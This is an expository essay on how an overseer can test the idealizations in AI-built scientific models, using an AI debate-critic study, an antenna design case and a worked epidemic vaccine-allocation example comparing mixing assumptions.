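Ren and colleagues describe the design of a radio antenna array in which the signal leaking sideways had to stay below 12.6 percent of the main beam's power (−9 decibels). For one design, a model that ignored how the antennas affect one another predicted 5.9 percent, but a fuller simulation gave 22 percent. In a wider search, 45 of 785 candidates met the limits in the simpler model but not in the fuller one. Optimization makes this problem worse because it selects the designs with the best predicted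 performance, which are often the ones whose performance the model overestimates. The overseer should therefore check limits with a model that doesn't share the idealization.

### A second AI that attacks the assumptions

In FrontierPhysics, a second AI system checked each paper against criteria that the task's author had written. A critic without such a list has to come up with its own objections. In *Sci-Mind* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one AI model plays two characters. The Theorist proposes a model and tries to make the mathematics coherent, while the Pragmatist looks for conflicts with the available data. For each objection, the Pragmatist has to name the standard that the proposal violates, cite the conflicting evidence and suggest a fix. The debate ends when a moderator's combined score stops changing and both sides' scores are high enough, or after six rounds.

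In one example, an AI system had to predict how an invasive species would spread across 48 counties. It first considered an equation for diffusion through continuous space. But the data included no exact locations, only population counts and environmental conditions for each county and a record of which counties share a border. The system therefore switched to a model in which the species spreads across shared borders and grows at a rate that depends on each county's conditions.

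That was a sensible objection, but it was about which model the data could support, not which model was true of the species. The new model also has idealizations. It treats all shared borders alike and assumes the species can't jump over a county. The second assumption would be bad for a beetle that travels in truckloads of firewood, but a critic that only checked whether the necessary data existed wouldn't object to it.

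Jia and colleagues tested which features of the debate mattered. With GPT-4o, the system scored 7.45 out of 10 for modeling rigor without a debate, 7.68 when the model criticized its own work, 7.92 when the debaters shared a goal, and 8.92 in the full version. This suggests that a critic with a different goal helps more than one with the same goal. However, automated graders gave these scores using the generic rubric from the MM-Bench benchmark. Liu and colleagues' contest study used the same kind of rubric as its baseline, which had an ICC of 0.012. The graders also rated the system's rigor above that of award-winning human teams, who scored 7.91, even though GPT-4o was already an old model. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the debate led to better assumptions.

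Jia and colleagues worry that a model criticizing itself becomes an echo chamber, but they changed only the critic's goal and used the same model for both roles. The critic will therefore probably miss the same kinds of errors as the model it criticizes.

An overseer can use a model from a different company as the critic, and have it list the assumptions it would expect from the problem alone before it reads the solution. The list should come first because AI agents tend to copy work they have read, as Gao and Xiao found. A critic told to attack will also nearly always find something to say, so the overseer can require a rough estimate of how much each objection would change the answer, in the answer's units, and ignore objections whose effect is well within the tolerance.

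### An epidemic model in which everyone mixes equally

Suppose an AI system has to model a new infection in a town of 100,000 people, and it assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Early cases infect two other people each, so it sets this number, called R₀, to 2. If a fraction z of the town eventually catches the infection, each person's chance of escaping it is e^(−R₀z). The fraction infected is therefore

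z = 1 − e^(−R₀z),

which gives 0.797, or 79,700 infections.

The town's health department wants to use the model for two purposes. The first is to estimate the total number of infections so it can decide how many test kits to order. An error of up to a third is acceptable because spare kits can be stored. The second is to decide who should get its 10,000 doses of a vaccine before the infection spreads, to prevent as many infections as possible. The vaccine gives complete protection.

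The overseer should first ask what kind of idealization this is. If the system says that equal mixing keeps the equations simple, that is a poor defense, since a computer can solve a model with several groups in seconds, although the town may not have data on who meets whom. AI systems can build such models, and Ren and colleagues show an epidemic model from their system that takes a table of contacts between groups as an input. The system might instead say that differences in contact hardly affect the result. This could be true for the total, but it can't be true for the vaccine, because everyone in the model is identical. The model predicts that 10,000 doses will prevent 13,800 infections whoever gets them, so it can't help the department choose whom to vaccinate.

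A rough calculation shows how large the neglected effect might be. Suppose a fifth of the town, mostly schoolchildren, has twice as many contacts as everyone else. Each of them is twice as likely to catch the infection and, once infected, passes it to twice as many people. Early in the outbreak, vaccinating one of them therefore prevents about four times as much transmission as vaccinating someone else. For the same R₀, the total number of infections should be lower than with equal mixing, because high-contact people tend to catch the infection first, and once they are immune, it spreads less easily among the rest. This argument doesn't show how much lower the total would be.

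To find out, the overseer can have the system relax the assumption and solve the problem again. Let H be the fraction of the high-contact group that eventually catches the infection, and L the fraction of everyone else. If people meet in proportion to how many contacts they have, and R₀ is still 2, then

H = 1 − e^(−2Φ), L = 1 − e^(−Φ), with Φ = 0.5H + L.

The solution is H = 0.89 and L = 0.67, or 71,800 infections in all. Equal mixing overestimates the total by 11 percent.

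The overseer should also check where R₀ came from. If the system had calculated it from the average number of contacts instead of from early cases, it would have got 1.8 and a total of 73,200, only 2 percent too high. But that accuracy would be luck, because an R₀ that was too low would offset the error from assuming equal mixing.

The model with two groups is also idealized, because it ignores the fact that schoolchildren mostly meet other schoolchildren. A third model can assume that half of everyone's contacts are within their own group and that the rest are spread as before. The table compares all three models.

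| | Equal mixing | Two groups, mixing in proportion to contacts | Two groups, half of contacts within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections without vaccine | 79,700 | 71,800 | 61,800 |
| Infections prevented by 10,000 doses for high-contact people | 13,800 | 25,000 | 24,300 |
| Infections prevented by 10,000 doses for other people | 13,800 | 11,100 | 11,200 |
| High-contact share of early cases | 20% | 33% | 50% |

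The equal-mixing total looks worse when compared with the rival model, at 29 percent too high, but both models with groups give nearly the same advice about the vaccine. They could still share an error, for example because neither allows for immunity from an earlier outbreak. If most of the schoolchildren were already immune, most of the doses given to them would be wasted.

Independent data on who gets infected first can help in choosing among the three models, because their predictions differ, as the last row of the table shows. If mixing is equal, about 60 of the first 300 cases should be in the high-contact group, compared with 100 or 150 in the other models. Those differences are too large to be chance if the cases are a fair sample. They might not be, since children with mild symptoms may never get tested, so testing a random sample of the town would be better. Blood tests would also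 show who was already immune. The total number of cases would be much less useful, because a small change in R₀ could make any of the models fit.

Equal mixing is defensible for ordering test kits. The error is between 11 and 29 percent in the models with groups, which is within the tolerance. The system should add that its total is probably too high. If the tolerance were 15 percent, equal mixing would be defensible only if data showed that the groups mix freely. Uncertainty about R₀ may matter more, since an R₀ of 1.5 would lower the equal-mixing total to 58,300.

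Equal mixing is a bad idealization for allocating the vaccine because it makes doses interchangeable in the model. If the department relied on this and gave all the doses to low-contact people, it would prevent fewer than half the infections it could have.

Whether schoolchildren should come first still depends on the department's goal. Suppose the infection kills only the elderly, and the town's 10,000 elderly people are all in the low-contact group. Vaccinating them would prevent every death. Vaccinating high-contact people would prevent more infections, but about half of the elderly would still catch the disease. A department that wants to prevent deaths therefore needs a model that includes each group's risk of dying, and the overseer has to find out the department's goal before judging the AI's choice.
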